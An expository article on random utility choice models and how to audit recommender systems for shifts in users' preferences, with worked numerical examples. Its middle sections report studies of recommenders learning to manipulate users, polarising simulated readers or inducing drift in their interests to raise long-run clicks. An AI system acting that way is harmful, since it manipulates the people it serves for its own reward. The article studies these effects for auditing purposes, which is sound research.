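# Random utility models and the auditing of recommenders for preference shifts

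## How do random utility models turn choices into preferences?

A random utility model is a statistical model of choice in which each person picks the option with the highest utility, a number for how much the person wants that option at that moment. Part of this number is random, because an observer never sees everything that influences a choice. Such models began in the psychology of perception in the 1920s, and economists later used them to study which occupation people enter, where they live and how they travel to the shops. Recommender systems, the software that selects which videos, posts or products a person sees on a platform, now generate records of choice on a far larger scale. But a feed that selects what someone watches for months may also change what that person wants to watch, a problem that travel surveys mostly avoid. A log of clicks that suggests people are satisfied could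 therefore come from a recommender that matched their existing tastes or from one that shaped those tastes.

A viewer opens a video app and finds three videos, which make up her menu: a football match, a cooking lesson and a news report. She picks the football. Economists who work with "revealed preference" infer that she prefers the football to the other two, because she could have chosen either of them. With enough menus they could recover her whole ranking, provided she were consistent. But a week later she is offered the same three videos and picks the cooking lesson, which contradicts her first choice if both are read strictly as revealing her preferences.

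McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of the field by the economist who later won a Nobel prize for this work, traces the way out to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In two papers of 1927 Thurstone supposed that a person draws a utility scale at random from a set of them and then picks whatever scores highest on the scale drawn. The usual notation splits the utility of option j into two parts:

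Uⱼ = Vⱼ + εⱼ

Vⱼ is the systematic part, the average utility of the option, which an analyst can relate to recorded data such as a video's topic and length or the viewer's age. The random part, εⱼ, covers the rest of the utility. The viewer picks video j when Uⱼ is larger than the utility of every other video on the menu. This happens when εₖ − εⱼ is smaller than Vⱼ − Vₖ for every other video k, so the probability of choosing j depends only on differences between utilities.

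The randomness in a random utility model can come from one person whose mood changes from evening to evening, or from differences between people who each have a settled ranking that the observer cannot see. McFadden points out that the two readings are formally equivalent for single choices, and Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, also allows either one. If football takes 60 per cent of choices, one viewer may want football three evenings in five, or three in five viewers may always want it. Economists liked the reading with many people because each person in it still maximises utility in the standard way.

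### The logit formula

To get numbers out of the model, an analyst has to assume something about how the random parts vary. Thurstone took them to be normally distributed, which gives the model called probit. With two options that works well. With more than four, McFadden judged in 1976, the computation was too heavy for routine use. A slightly lopsided bell curve makes the algebra far easier. Suppose each εⱼ is drawn independently, and the probability that it falls below a value y is exp(−e⁻ʸ). McFadden calls this the Weibull distribution; most textbooks now call it the Gumbel or type I extreme value distribution. The choice probabilities then take the form of the multinomial logit:

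Pⱼ = exp(Vⱼ) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ))

McFadden had also shown the converse. If the random parts are independent and share one distribution, that distribution must be the Gumbel to yield the logit formula.

If the football, cooking and news videos have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives football about 66.5 per cent of choices, cooking 24.5 per cent and news 9.0 per cent. The news still has the highest total utility about one time in eleven, on evenings when its random part happens to be large.

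If the news report is taken off the menu, football's share rises to 73.1 per cent and cooking's to 26.9, but the ratio between them stays at about 2.72 to 1. The odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer, a property called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". The psychologist Duncan Luce took it as an axiom in 1959 and derived the formula from it. The property is convenient because an analyst who has estimated the utilities can predict shares on menus that nobody has yet seen.

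The logit model's assumption that adding an option leaves the odds between the existing ones unchanged is also often false. McFadden gives the example of a choice between a bicycle and a pony. Suppose people divide evenly between the two, and then a second bicycle is added that differs from the first only in colour. The pony should keep its half, and the two bicycles should share the other half. But the logit formula keeps the odds between the pony and the first bicycle at one to one, so it gives each option a third, and the pony's share falls from a half to a third. McFadden credits this objection to the economist Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960. Video menus contain many such near-duplicates, such as five clips of the same goal or a dozen recipes for the same dish.

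Mixed logit fixes this by letting the systematic utilities differ from person to person. The analyst applies the logit formula to each type of viewer and averages the results, weighted by how common each type is. Suppose half of all viewers give any football clip a utility of 3 and a cooking lesson 0, and the other half have the reverse tastes. With one clip and one lesson on the menu, each gets 50 per cent of choices. If a second, near-identical football clip is added, the lesson gets 46.7 per cent and each clip gets 26.7. Plain logit with equal average utilities would give each of the three 33.3 per cent. Within each half of the audience, the second clip still doesn't change the odds between the first clip and the lesson. Those odds change across the whole audience because the second clip takes its viewers mostly from the first.

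Train (2012), in *Mixed Logit*, lists three limits of the standard logit formula that mixed logit removes. Mixed logit allows tastes to vary randomly across people, options to substitute for one another in any pattern, and the unobserved part of a person's utility to persist from one occasion to the next. This persistence matters most for a platform, where the same person chooses thousands of times and their tastes usually carry over from one day to the next. McFadden and Train, in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired. Because mixed logit is flexible enough to fit many data sets, a good fit is weak evidence that the analyst has the right mixture of tastes.

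### What choices leave open

Some features of utility can't be recovered from any number of choices, and the first is the zero point. Adding 10 to each utility in the example gives the three videos utilities of 12, 11 and 10, but every share stays the same because the extra 10 cancels from the top and bottom of the formula. Choices among videos can therefore show that a viewer likes football more than news, but not that she likes either very much, or that she likes everything on the app less than she did a year ago. Adding "close the app" to the menu helps a little, since it measures the videos against leaving. But if life away from the app has become duller too, the comparison won't show this decline.

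The scale of utility has a similar problem. A logit model has a scale parameter, usually written μ, that sets the amount of noise. The textbook chapter *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of the random part of utility as π²/(6μ²), so a larger μ means less noise. Including μ in the formula changes exp(Vⱼ) to exp(μVⱼ), so only the product μVⱼ affects choices. Utilities of 4, 2 and 0 with μ at one half give the same shares as utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with μ at one. Analysts normally set μ to one, which does no harm while they study a single population at a single time.

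It can mislead them when they compare two periods. Suppose football's share on the same three-video menu rises from 66.5 to 86.7 per cent over a year, while cooking falls to 11.7 and news to 1.6. One explanation is that the utilities have doubled, to 4, 2 and 0, and the viewer now cares much more about the difference between football and everything else. Another is that her tastes have not changed and the noise has halved, perhaps because better thumbnails have reduced the number of mistaken taps. Both explanations fit all three shares perfectly. Given the logit form, the shares determine only the order of the utilities and the relative size of the gaps between them.

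Without the logit form, choice shares may not be enough to determine even the mix of rankings in a population. Consider two football clips, A and B, and two news clips, C and D. In one town, half the viewers rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. The towns have no ranking in common, yet every menu of these clips produces the same shares in both, because everyone prefers either football clip to either news clip and viewers split evenly within each pair. The towns differ only in whether the viewers who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, as in the first town, or D to C, as in the second. An observer cannot tell the towns apart from pooled shares, but can do so from a log that links choices to accounts, if it shows the same person choosing between A and B and between C and D.

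### When data can reject the model

Despite this freedom, random utility models rule out some patterns of choice. The simplest restriction is regularity: adding an item to a menu cannot raise the share of an item that was already there. If a draw of utilities ranks a football video first among four videos, it also ranks that video first among any three of them that include it. The football video is therefore chosen at least as often from the three as from the four. Regularity holds for logit, probit, mixed logit and every other random utility model.

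People sometimes appear to break regularity. In the best-known case, shoppers bought jam 12 per cent of the time when a stall offered a limited range and 2 per cent of the time when it offered an extensive one. If "buy nothing" counts as an option, its share rose from 88 to 98 per cent when more jams were available, an effect researchers call choice overload. A decoy, an inferior version of a product that makes the original sell better, would also break regularity, though some replication attempts have found decoy effects only in stylised laboratory tasks that describe the options in numbers.

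Regularity is the simplest of a set of conditions named after Henry Block and Jacob Marschak. In the three-video example, football's share is 73.1 per cent without the news report and 66.5 per cent with it. The difference is the share of evenings, 6.6 per cent, on which the viewer ranks news first, football second and cooking last, so that football wins only if the news is absent. That share cannot be negative. The general calculation starts with an item's share on a menu, subtracts its shares on all the menus formed by adding one item, adds back its shares on those formed by adding two, and so on with alternating signs. The result is the share of draws in which the item beats everything else on the menu and loses to everything off it. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) recounts that Block and Marschak proved none of these quantities can be negative if a random utility model generated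 the data, and that Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, that some random utility model fits the data if none of them is negative. With three items in all, regularity is enough to guarantee that the other conditions hold, but with four or more, data can satisfy regularity and still violate them.

This method requires choice shares from every possible menu, and twenty videos make more than a million menus. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a condition, the axiom of revealed stochastic preference, that works with whichever menus the observer has. In Stoye's restatement, the observed probabilities of any list of choices, with repeats allowed, must add up to no more than the largest number of those choices that a single consistent ranking could produce.

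Suppose 70 per cent of viewers pick football over cooking, 70 per cent pick cooking over news, and 70 per cent pick news over football. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of those choices, because agreeing with all three would make it circular. If every viewer has a consistent ranking, the three probabilities can therefore add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.1, so no population of consistent viewers could have produced them. At 60 per cent each, the total would be 1.8 and the choices would fit the model, even though the majority preferences would still be circular.

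Checking the condition on real data was long nearly impracticable because the number of possible rankings grows so quickly that 25 options have about 15 septillion. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, used the Block-Marschak inequalities and a related network representation to cut one such test from 57 hours to about 25 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The data were choices among 25 options from a pilot experiment on choice overload by Mark Dean and colleagues. The evidence against the model was generally stronger with all 25 options than in random subsets of 12 options plus the default, so a test with few options may miss failures that a test with more would detect. Chang and colleagues also tested two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Both made choices that no random utility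 model could generate, which is a reason for caution about using such systems in place of human viewers.

### Two assumptions about menus

A failed test shows that no single distribution of rankings explains the choices on all the menus, but it does not show why. Viewers may be overwhelmed by long menus or overlook some of the options. Two other possible explanations correspond to two assumptions that textbooks often do not distinguish. Both assumptions are present in McFadden's crowd reading of the model, in which an experimenter draws people at random from a population with "differing, but fixed, utility functions" and offers each person one choice.

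One assumption is that preferences are fixed, meaning that they do not respond to the menus people see. This holds when each person chooses only once, because there are no earlier menus for their tastes to respond to. The other assumption is that the menus people see are independent of their preferences, which the random draw ensures. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A football fan's feed may be full of football because of her preferences, even if her tastes are settled. An experimenter who assigns menus by coin toss makes them independent of preferences, but the menus may still change what people want. An analyst of a platform's log usually can't rely on either assumption, because the recommender assigns menus by predicted preference and the same people return day after day, with tastes that may depend on what they chose before.

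A random utility model lets a viewer's tastes vary, so she may want comedy on Friday and a documentary on Sunday. Her preferences are "fixed" if her utilities come from the same distribution whichever menu she is offered. Stoye calls this distribution "arbitrary but fixed", since it can have any shape. For a recommender, fixed preferences are therefore preferences that the recommender does not affect. A viewer's preferences can be fixed in this sense even if her wishes swing wildly from day to day, but not if they drift slowly and steadily towards whatever her feed has been showing her.

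### What a recommender can change

A typical recommender works in a loop. It selects candidates from a large stock of videos, and a statistical model predicts how the viewer would engage with each one, including whether she would click, how long she would watch and whether she would come back the next day. The system ranks the candidates by those predictions, shows her the top few as her menu, and logs what it showed and what she did. Engineers then retrain the model on the new log, often at least once a day. Predicted engagement plays much the same role as Vⱼ in a logit model, but the recommender also uses its estimates to choose the next menu, which affects the data used for the next estimates.

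Such a system can change what the viewer picks in four ways, most directly by changing the menu. When the recommender drops the news report, football rises from 66.5 to 73.1 per cent of her choices, even though nothing about her has changed. The logit formula handles this as long as the log records which options were on the screen.

Attention is harder to deal with, because a log records what the app displayed but seldom what the viewer noticed. Suppose a new layout pushes the football match to the edge of the screen, and she overlooks it on three evenings in ten. On those evenings she chooses between cooking and news as if the match were not there. Football's share of her choices falls to about 47 per cent overall, while cooking rises to 39 and news to 14. An analyst who assumes she saw all three videos will fit a logit model to these shares and get utilities of about 1.18 for football,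 1 for cooking and 0 for news. Her utility for football is still 2, since she wanted the match as much as ever whenever she noticed it, but the analyst would naturally conclude that it had dropped to 1.18. The shares on this one menu can't reveal the mistake, because the model fits them exactly.

A recommender can also change what the viewer knows. She may learn from a caption that the cooking lesson is by a chef she admires, or from a preview that the football match is a repeat. She then revises her estimate of how much she would enjoy each video, and her choice may change even though she enjoys the same things in a video as before. If she had known about the chef last week, she would have picked the lesson then.

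The last route is a change in taste. After some months of a feed heavy with cooking, the viewer may want cooking lessons more than she used to, even though the menu, her attention to each item and her knowledge of what each contains are the same. Only this is a shift in preference. In practice, it is sometimes hard to separate from a change in information. Someone who comes to love cooking videos by watching forty of them has also learned something about the videos and perhaps about herself, so the change may be partly learning and partly a new want. In the bare formula, a change of taste and a change of information both appear as a new value of Vⱼ, and the overlooked football match can look like either.

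## Why might training on engagement change what users want?

A recommender that maximises engagement can change a viewer's tastes even if nobody designed it to, because some tastes bring more watch time than others. Suppose a viewer watches familiar football videos for 30 minutes a day. If the app shows her cooking lessons instead, she watches for only 10 minutes on the first day. But there is a 0.4 chance that she acquires a taste for them and watches for 50 minutes a day from then on, perhaps because the app has thousands of good cooking lessons and only a few good matches. Otherwise she goes back to watching football for 30 minutes a day.

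After the first day, switching to cooking produces an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 38 minutes of viewing a day. The switch reduces viewing by 20 minutes on day one and increases it by 8 minutes on each later day. Over three days, football still produces more viewing, with 90 minutes against 86 for cooking. Over four days, cooking produces 124 minutes against 120, and over thirty days, 1,112 against 900. A system that maximises today's watch time will therefore keep showing football, while one that maximises the total over four or more days will switch to cooking.

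Engineers can give a recommender this longer horizon through reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise the sum of its rewards over a series of actions. They usually discount later rewards, so that a minute tomorrow counts as some fraction γ of a minute today. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. With no end date, the recommender chooses cooking if γ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. It can learn to make this switch without any representation of the viewer's tastes, as long as cooking lessons tend to come before days of longer viewing in the training data.

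### Tampering in a simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, coined the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions to gain later engagement. By their definition, a recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

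Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated users who each received 30 political articles, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article, and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on an article of either other kind. They added a rule, loosely based on studies of polarisation, that articles from the opposing side make users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. They then used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, to train a recommender to maximise clicks.

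The trained system showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which now got more clicks than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrist users, whom the system could not usefully polarise, mostly got what they already liked.

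The simulation shows that ordinary training can find such a strategy when it gets more clicks, but Kasirzadeh and Evans built in that advantage through the polarisation rule. The advantage was also small. A crude alternative, which chose sources at random for ten articles and then stayed with whichever had done best, got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans found it worrying that repeated training runs still arrived at the polarising strategy when a safer one would have done nearly as well.

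### Narrowing through retraining

A recommender with γ = 0 gives no weight to later clicks, so it gains nothing by changing a viewer's tastes, but it can still narrow what she sees. Suppose she is equally likely to click on football and cooking, at 50 per cent each, and the app has shown her each topic ten times. By luck she clicked on football six times and on cooking four times. A system that always shows the topic with the higher click rate now shows only football. Football's measured rate soon settles near 50 per cent, but cooking's stays at 40 because the app never shows it again. The log fills up with football, although her tastes have not changed.

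Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, found a similar effect in simulated communities of 100 users. Each user had fixed preferences and chose items based partly on those preferences and partly on the items' positions in the list. When each recommender was trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level that ideal recommendations would have produced. When it was retrained every round on choices it had already influenced, the overlap kept growing past that level with no matching gain in utility. Users who benefited less from the system generally made choices closer to their nearest neighbour's. Since preferences could not change in this simulation, narrower choices do not by themselves show that tastes have changed.

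If exposure does affect taste, however, the same loop can shift preferences as well as behaviour. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user whose interest in an item changed slightly whenever she clicked on it or passed over it, so that her interest in some items was self-reinforcing. Each recommender picked five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 steps. All the systems that favoured items with high predicted interest soon narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to five items. Random recommendations also changed her interests, but much more slowly.

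Jiang and colleagues included two systems with perfect information. One was given the user's current interests and served the items she liked most. The other was given how quickly each item would build her interest and served the fastest, which maximised engagement in the long run. This second system shifted her interests much faster than any other. The difference between the two roughly shows how much optimising for the long run can add to the drift that short-sighted recommendation already causes. The size of both effects depends on the assumption that interest can grow without limit, whereas real viewers get bored.

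Retraining can also widen a feed, depending on what recommendations engineers add to it. Engineers at the Chinese shopping app Dewu added a source of recommendations from outside users' usual interests and tested it on 10 per cent of users. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that the resulting clicks entered the training data and that the app's other sources of recommendations quickly picked up the new interests.

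### When a short horizon is not enough

An obvious safeguard against tampering is to reward a recommender only for the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how reliable this safeguard is in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better, but also by making them more predictable or driving away those who are hard to predict. An incentive to cause such a shift exists whenever the shift would improve performance, and it is "hidden" if the training method doesn't respond to it.

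In one of their tests, a learner could "cooperate", which lost it half a point immediately but added a full point to its reward in the next round. This is the same kind of trade as showing the cooking lessons. The researchers set γ to zero, so the learner should never have cooperated, and the basic version almost never did. They then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this selection, large populations often cooperated, partly because copies that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when the copies were compared. Q-learning with γ at zero sometimes cooperated even without selection. In three runs out of five it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, because it tended to repeat its last action and so linked cooperation with the reward for having cooperated before.

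Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender and assumed that showing an article raises interest in its topic. Selecting among copies of the recommender improved its accuracy and made readers' interests drift faster and further, although the extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Because the model assumed that interests drift, the finding is only that selection increased the drift. A platform has a comparable selection step if it trains its ranker on immediate clicks but keeps whichever version retains the most users in a month-long test.

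### What platforms optimise now

Large platforms have since moved towards longer-run goals, mostly without full reinforcement learning. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach at Pinterest, a platform for saving and sharing images. Return visits are hard to train on because they come late and are hard to trace to any one recommendation. The engineers therefore looked for single-day behaviour that predicts whether someone active at most one day a week will be active at least three days in each of the next two weeks. They then rewarded the ranker when users behaved in similar ways.

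One of Pinterest's rewards applies when a user engages with an item unlike any of her established interests. In a test on the home feed, engineers doubled the weight of such cases in training. Time spent rose by 0.15 per cent, and the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content ("use cases" in Pinterest's terms) rose by 0.18 per cent. Outside the model, the engineers also tune the weights on the ranker's predictions, aiming to raise retention while holding immediate engagement steady. That gives Pinterest a selection step of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied, even though the ranker itself learns from ordinary supervised examples.

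Netflix has taken a similar route. *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranker built on a large language model and trained with rewards that estimate how strongly each short-term event correlates with long-term outcomes. Netflix's engineers found this easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning. The Chinese video platform Kuaishou has gone further with a generative recommender, a single model that does the work of a multi-stage system and is trained partly by reinforcement learning. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the best version raised time in the app by 0.54 and 1.24 per cent and a seven-day retention measure by 0.05 and 0.08 per cent in a one-week test on two feeds with 400 million daily users. By early 2026 Kuaishou had a successor in production, and *PIT* (2026) gives the same two measures as its main criteria.

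Seven days, or Pinterest's two weeks, would be long enough for the new taste in the 30-minute example to increase engagement. The incentive to change tastes can therefore arise in systems of this size, through training or through the choice of which version to keep. These tests don't show whether any user's tastes changed, because they measured time, saves and return visits rather than preferences.

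### Long sessions and stable wants

Engagement can also rise when a viewer's preferences stay the same and the app satisfies them less well. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a viewer to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, though she would rather he moved it. They model a person as having an impulsive self and a considered self, and treat the considered self's preferences as what the person actually wants.

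After each item, the considered self wants to continue with probability q. While this lasts, each item has an average value v, minus W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her and still cost W each. But every item also has a probability p of triggering an impulse to watch the next one, and she can leave only when the impulse fails. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. If she visits the app, the expected results are:

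Items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wants and the second covers those she watches on impulse afterwards. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. With q at 8/9 and p at 0, she watches nine items on average, wants all of them, and gets a utility of 9. With q and p both at 0.8, she also watches nine items on average, but she wants only five of them, and her utility is 5 − 4 = 1. An analyst who sees only the average session length can't tell these two cases apart.

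If engineers then raise p from 0.8 to 5/6, the average session lengthens to ten items and her utility falls to zero. Any further increase makes a visit worse than staying away, so she stops opening the app. The engineers would see engagement rise steadily until she suddenly quit. But if moreish content is also more valuable to her, engagement and utility can rise together for a while before they diverge.

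Kleinberg and colleagues assume that preferences are stable. They distinguish moreishness, which makes content hard to stop consuming, from addiction, in which past consumption changes how much a person gets from later consumption. If a viewer's daily watch time rises from 30 minutes to 50, the app may have found videos that better suit her existing tastes, changed her tastes, or found videos that are harder to stop watching. Because any of these would produce the same rise, high engagement is not good evidence that a recommender has served someone well or changed what she wants.

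### Was the demand already there?

The 30-minute example also has a more innocent reading, in which the recommender helps the viewer discover an existing taste instead of creating a new one. The 0.4 could be the chance that the viewer would always have enjoyed cooking lessons but had never tried one. Every total in the example would stay the same.

People don't know everything they would like. Chaney and colleagues divided the utility of each item into a part that the user knows and a part that she doesn't, and remarked that recommenders would be useless without the unknown part. Information alone can change what people watch. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a five-week experiment on tens of millions of members, in which adding short explanations to recommendations shifted viewing by 0.2 per cent towards titles that members had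 not watched before. The effect is small, but better information explains it more easily than new tastes do.

Some platforms use metrics that treat new interests as discovered rather than created. *Optimizing Recall or Relevance?* (2025) reports a 0.33 per cent rise in the "novel interest discovery rate" on a platform with billions of users. The name implies that the interests already existed, but the measure would rise just as much if the feed had created them. Pinterest's reward for unfamiliar content has the same ambiguity.

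Jiang and colleagues argue that a recommender can only speed up or slow down a drift in a user's interests, and that the drift depends on how those interests respond to what the user is shown. In support they cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Eytan Bakshy and colleagues, which found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. But earlier feeds may have influenced those choices.

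The idea that a recommender only helps a viewer find things she would already have liked is most convincing when one video or a line of description is enough to win her over. It is less so when her interest in cooking, for example, grows only after weeks of a feed full of cooking videos. In that case, the feed may have changed what she likes. The two explanations differ on what she would have wanted under a different feed, which her log doesn't record.

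## Can a log of choices separate taste from targeting?

A recommender picks menus by predicted preference, so people who see different menus usually have different tastes. When their choices differ, the cause may be the menus or their tastes. Kai Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, shows how much this can mislead an analyst, even when every menu is recorded and nobody's tastes change.

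Wang's example is a food-delivery app that lists a sushi restaurant, Aki, and a pizzeria, Bella Napoli. A third restaurant, Chiyo, then joins with high-end sushi that nobody orders online. Every customer ranks Chiyo last. Half are sushi lovers, who rank Aki first, and half are pizza lovers, who rank Bella Napoli first. The recommender adds Chiyo mainly to the feeds of people who have ordered sushi before. It makes some errors and does some exploration, so sushi lovers see the long feed of three restaurants with probability 0.9 and the short feed of two with probability 0.1. For pizza lovers, these probabilities are reversed.

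Out of 100 customers, 45 sushi lovers and 5 pizza lovers see the long feed, while 5 sushi lovers and 45 pizza lovers see the short one. No customer's order depends on whether Chiyo is there, so Aki would get 50 per cent of orders if everyone saw the same feed, whether long or short. With the customers split this way, though, Aki gets 90 per cent of the orders from the long feed and 10 per cent from the short feed. An analyst would see its share rise ninefold when Chiyo appears, which violates regularity and looks like a decoy effect.

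Wang argues that analysts should estimate this 50 per cent, the share of the whole population that would choose an item if everyone saw the same menu. Standard methods use the observed share instead. That works if menus are independent of preferences, as in a randomised trial, but the app's menus depend on them.

### Any single log fits fixed tastes

Wang proves that any single-period log of menu frequencies and choice shares, however strange the choices look, can be reproduced exactly by some population of people with fixed, consistent rankings and some rule for assigning menus to them.

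The population in the proof has one type of person for each combination of a menu and a choice in the log. People of that type rank the chosen item above everything else. They are as common in the population as the combination is in the log, and the platform shows them only that menu. Everyone then picks their favourite item, so all the shares match those in the log.

With targeting, viewers with consistent tastes can produce even the circular choices described earlier, in which 70 per cent pick football over cooking, cooking over news and news over football. Suppose that a third of viewers like football best, a third cooking and a third news. The recommender shows football with cooking to football fans 70 per cent of the time, and football with news the rest of the time. Cooking fans get cooking with news 70 per cent of the time and cooking with football otherwise, while news fans get news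 with football 70 per cent of the time and news with cooking otherwise. Each pair then goes to a third of the viewers, who produce exactly the 70 per cent shares by always picking their favourite.

The test still fails when choices are noisy. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) proves that a mixed logit can produce any set of choice shares if menus may depend on the person. In the paper's example, cat people and dog people choose pets with some randomness, and the share choosing a dog rises from 50 to 70 per cent when a fish is added to the menu. If everyone saw the same menu, the share would be 62.5 per cent with or without the fish. The paper also shows that the distortion requires both menus that depend on the person and tastes that differ between people, conditions that a recommender normally meets.

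The theorem means that fixed tastes and targeting can also explain a log from a recommender that changed tastes. Suppose 1,000 viewers all prefer football to cooking in January. The app gives half of them a feed heavy with cooking, and by June 400 of those 500 prefer cooking. The June log shows that 80 per cent of viewers with the cooking feed choose a cooking lesson over a football match, and that nobody with the other feed does. The same log would appear if 400 viewers had always preferred cooking and the recommender had given them the cooking feed, along with 100 football fans it misclassified. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the June log alone whether the recommender changed 400 people's tastes or none.

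The theorem covers a single choice from each person, or pooled shares that don't link choices to accounts. A log that links each viewer's choices can contradict fixed rankings, for example if a viewer picks football one week and cooking the next when both videos were on both menus. But random utility models allow for moods, so a reversal is evidence against fixed tastes only if her choices are not noisy. A recommender may also predict her moods from the time of day, which makes her menus depend on what she wants that evening. A lasting drift in her choices is harder to attribute to mood, but studying it requires repeated choices by the same people.

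### What the log still reveals

The log limits what people's rankings could be, even though it can't test whether people have consistent rankings. Wang finds these limits by treating the problem as one of transport. Each possible ranking is a warehouse, stocked with the share of the population that has that ranking. Each combination of a menu and a choice is a shop, which needs a delivery equal to the combination's frequency in the log. A warehouse can supply a shop only if people with that ranking would make that choice from that menu. A proposed mix of rankings fits the log if the warehouses can supply every shop in full.

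A theorem that David Gale proved in 1957 gives the exact condition for this. For any group of shops, the total they need must be no more than the total stock of the warehouses that can supply at least one of them. Checking every group would take far too long for a realistic menu. But Wang shows that the resulting bounds on an item's whole-population share reduce to simple sums:

Lower bound = frequency of choosing the item from menus that contain every option on the menu in question

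Upper bound = 1 − frequency of choosing a rival on that menu when the item was also available

On the short menu, these bounds give Aki's share exactly. All 100 customers could choose between Aki and Bella Napoli, because both restaurants are on both feeds. Fifty ordered from each, so Aki's share is 0.5.

Forty-five customers chose Aki from the long menu, which listed all three restaurants, so Aki's share would be at least 0.45 if everyone saw that menu. Fifty customers chose Bella Napoli when they could have had Aki, so Aki's share would be at most 0.5. The bounds differ because the five customers who ordered from Aki on the short feed might have preferred Chiyo if they had seen it. Chiyo's share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, because half the customers never had the chance to order from it. Even so, the bounds on Aki's share rule out the apparent decoy effect, because Aki would have a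 share of 0.5 without Chiyo and adding Chiyo cannot raise it.

These bounds are "sharp", meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or further assumptions. They are narrow here because everyone had the choice between sushi and pizza. Suppose instead that half the viewers of a video app see only football and news, the other half see only cooking and news, and 80 per cent of each group reject the news. Because the log contains no choice between football and cooking, the bounds on the share of viewers who prefer football to cooking run from 0 to 1, however many viewers there are. On a platform with millions of videos, many pairs rarely appear on the same menu, so Wang's example probably makes the method look more informative than it would be there.

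The same calculation gives a measure of targeting that Wang calls the "steering probability", which is the probability that a person who would choose a given item from a menu sees that menu. If menus were independent of preferences, it would equal the menu's overall frequency. The app shows the long feed to 50 per cent of all customers, but to between 90 per cent (0.45/0.5) and 100 per cent (0.45/0.45) of those who would choose Aki from it. The log therefore proves, without any assumption about how the recommender works, that the app directed this feed towards people who would order from Aki.

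An auditor could use this to show that targeting took place, but not that tastes changed. In the example with 1,000 viewers, Wang's bounds would correctly show that 40 per cent prefer cooking to football in June, and the steering probabilities would be the same, whichever history is true. Both calculations concern the preferences people have when they choose, which already include any change the feed has caused.

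### Comparing markets

To get exact answers instead of bounds, Wang compares several markets with different tastes. He assumes that the recommender follows the same rule for assigning menus in every market, and that a person's chance of seeing a menu depends only on what that person would choose from it. For example, two customers who would both order from Aki on the long feed must be equally likely to see that feed, even if one ranks pizza second and the other ranks it last. Each menu must also have some chance of reaching every type of person.

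Under these assumptions, the frequency of each menu-and-choice combination is its steering probability multiplied by the item's whole-population share. Only the share varies between markets. Wang's first city is the original example, where 5 per cent of customers order from Aki on the short feed and 45 per cent order from Bella Napoli on it. In another city, where tastes differ, the figures are 6 and 36 per cent. Let x be one divided by the steering probability for Aki on the short feed, and y the same for Bella Napoli. Each restaurant's share in a city is its frequency multiplied by x or y, and the two shares must sum to one:

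0.05x + 0.45y = 1

0.06x + 0.36y = 1

The only solution is x = 10 and y = 10/9, so the steering probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. Aki's whole-population share on this menu is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in the original city and 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 in the other. In the other city, Aki gets only 14 per cent of orders from the short feed, so an estimate that ignored the targeting would be far too low.

A menu of three restaurants has three unknown steering probabilities, so data from only two cities would leave infinitely many solutions. The method needs at least as many markets as menu items, which means at least twenty markets for a screen of twenty videos. Tastes must also differ enough between markets for the equations to be independent. Extra markets allow a partial check of the assumptions, because the equations may then have no solution. The analyst can also reject the assumptions if a steering probability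 comes out negative or above one. But a failed check does not show which assumption was wrong.

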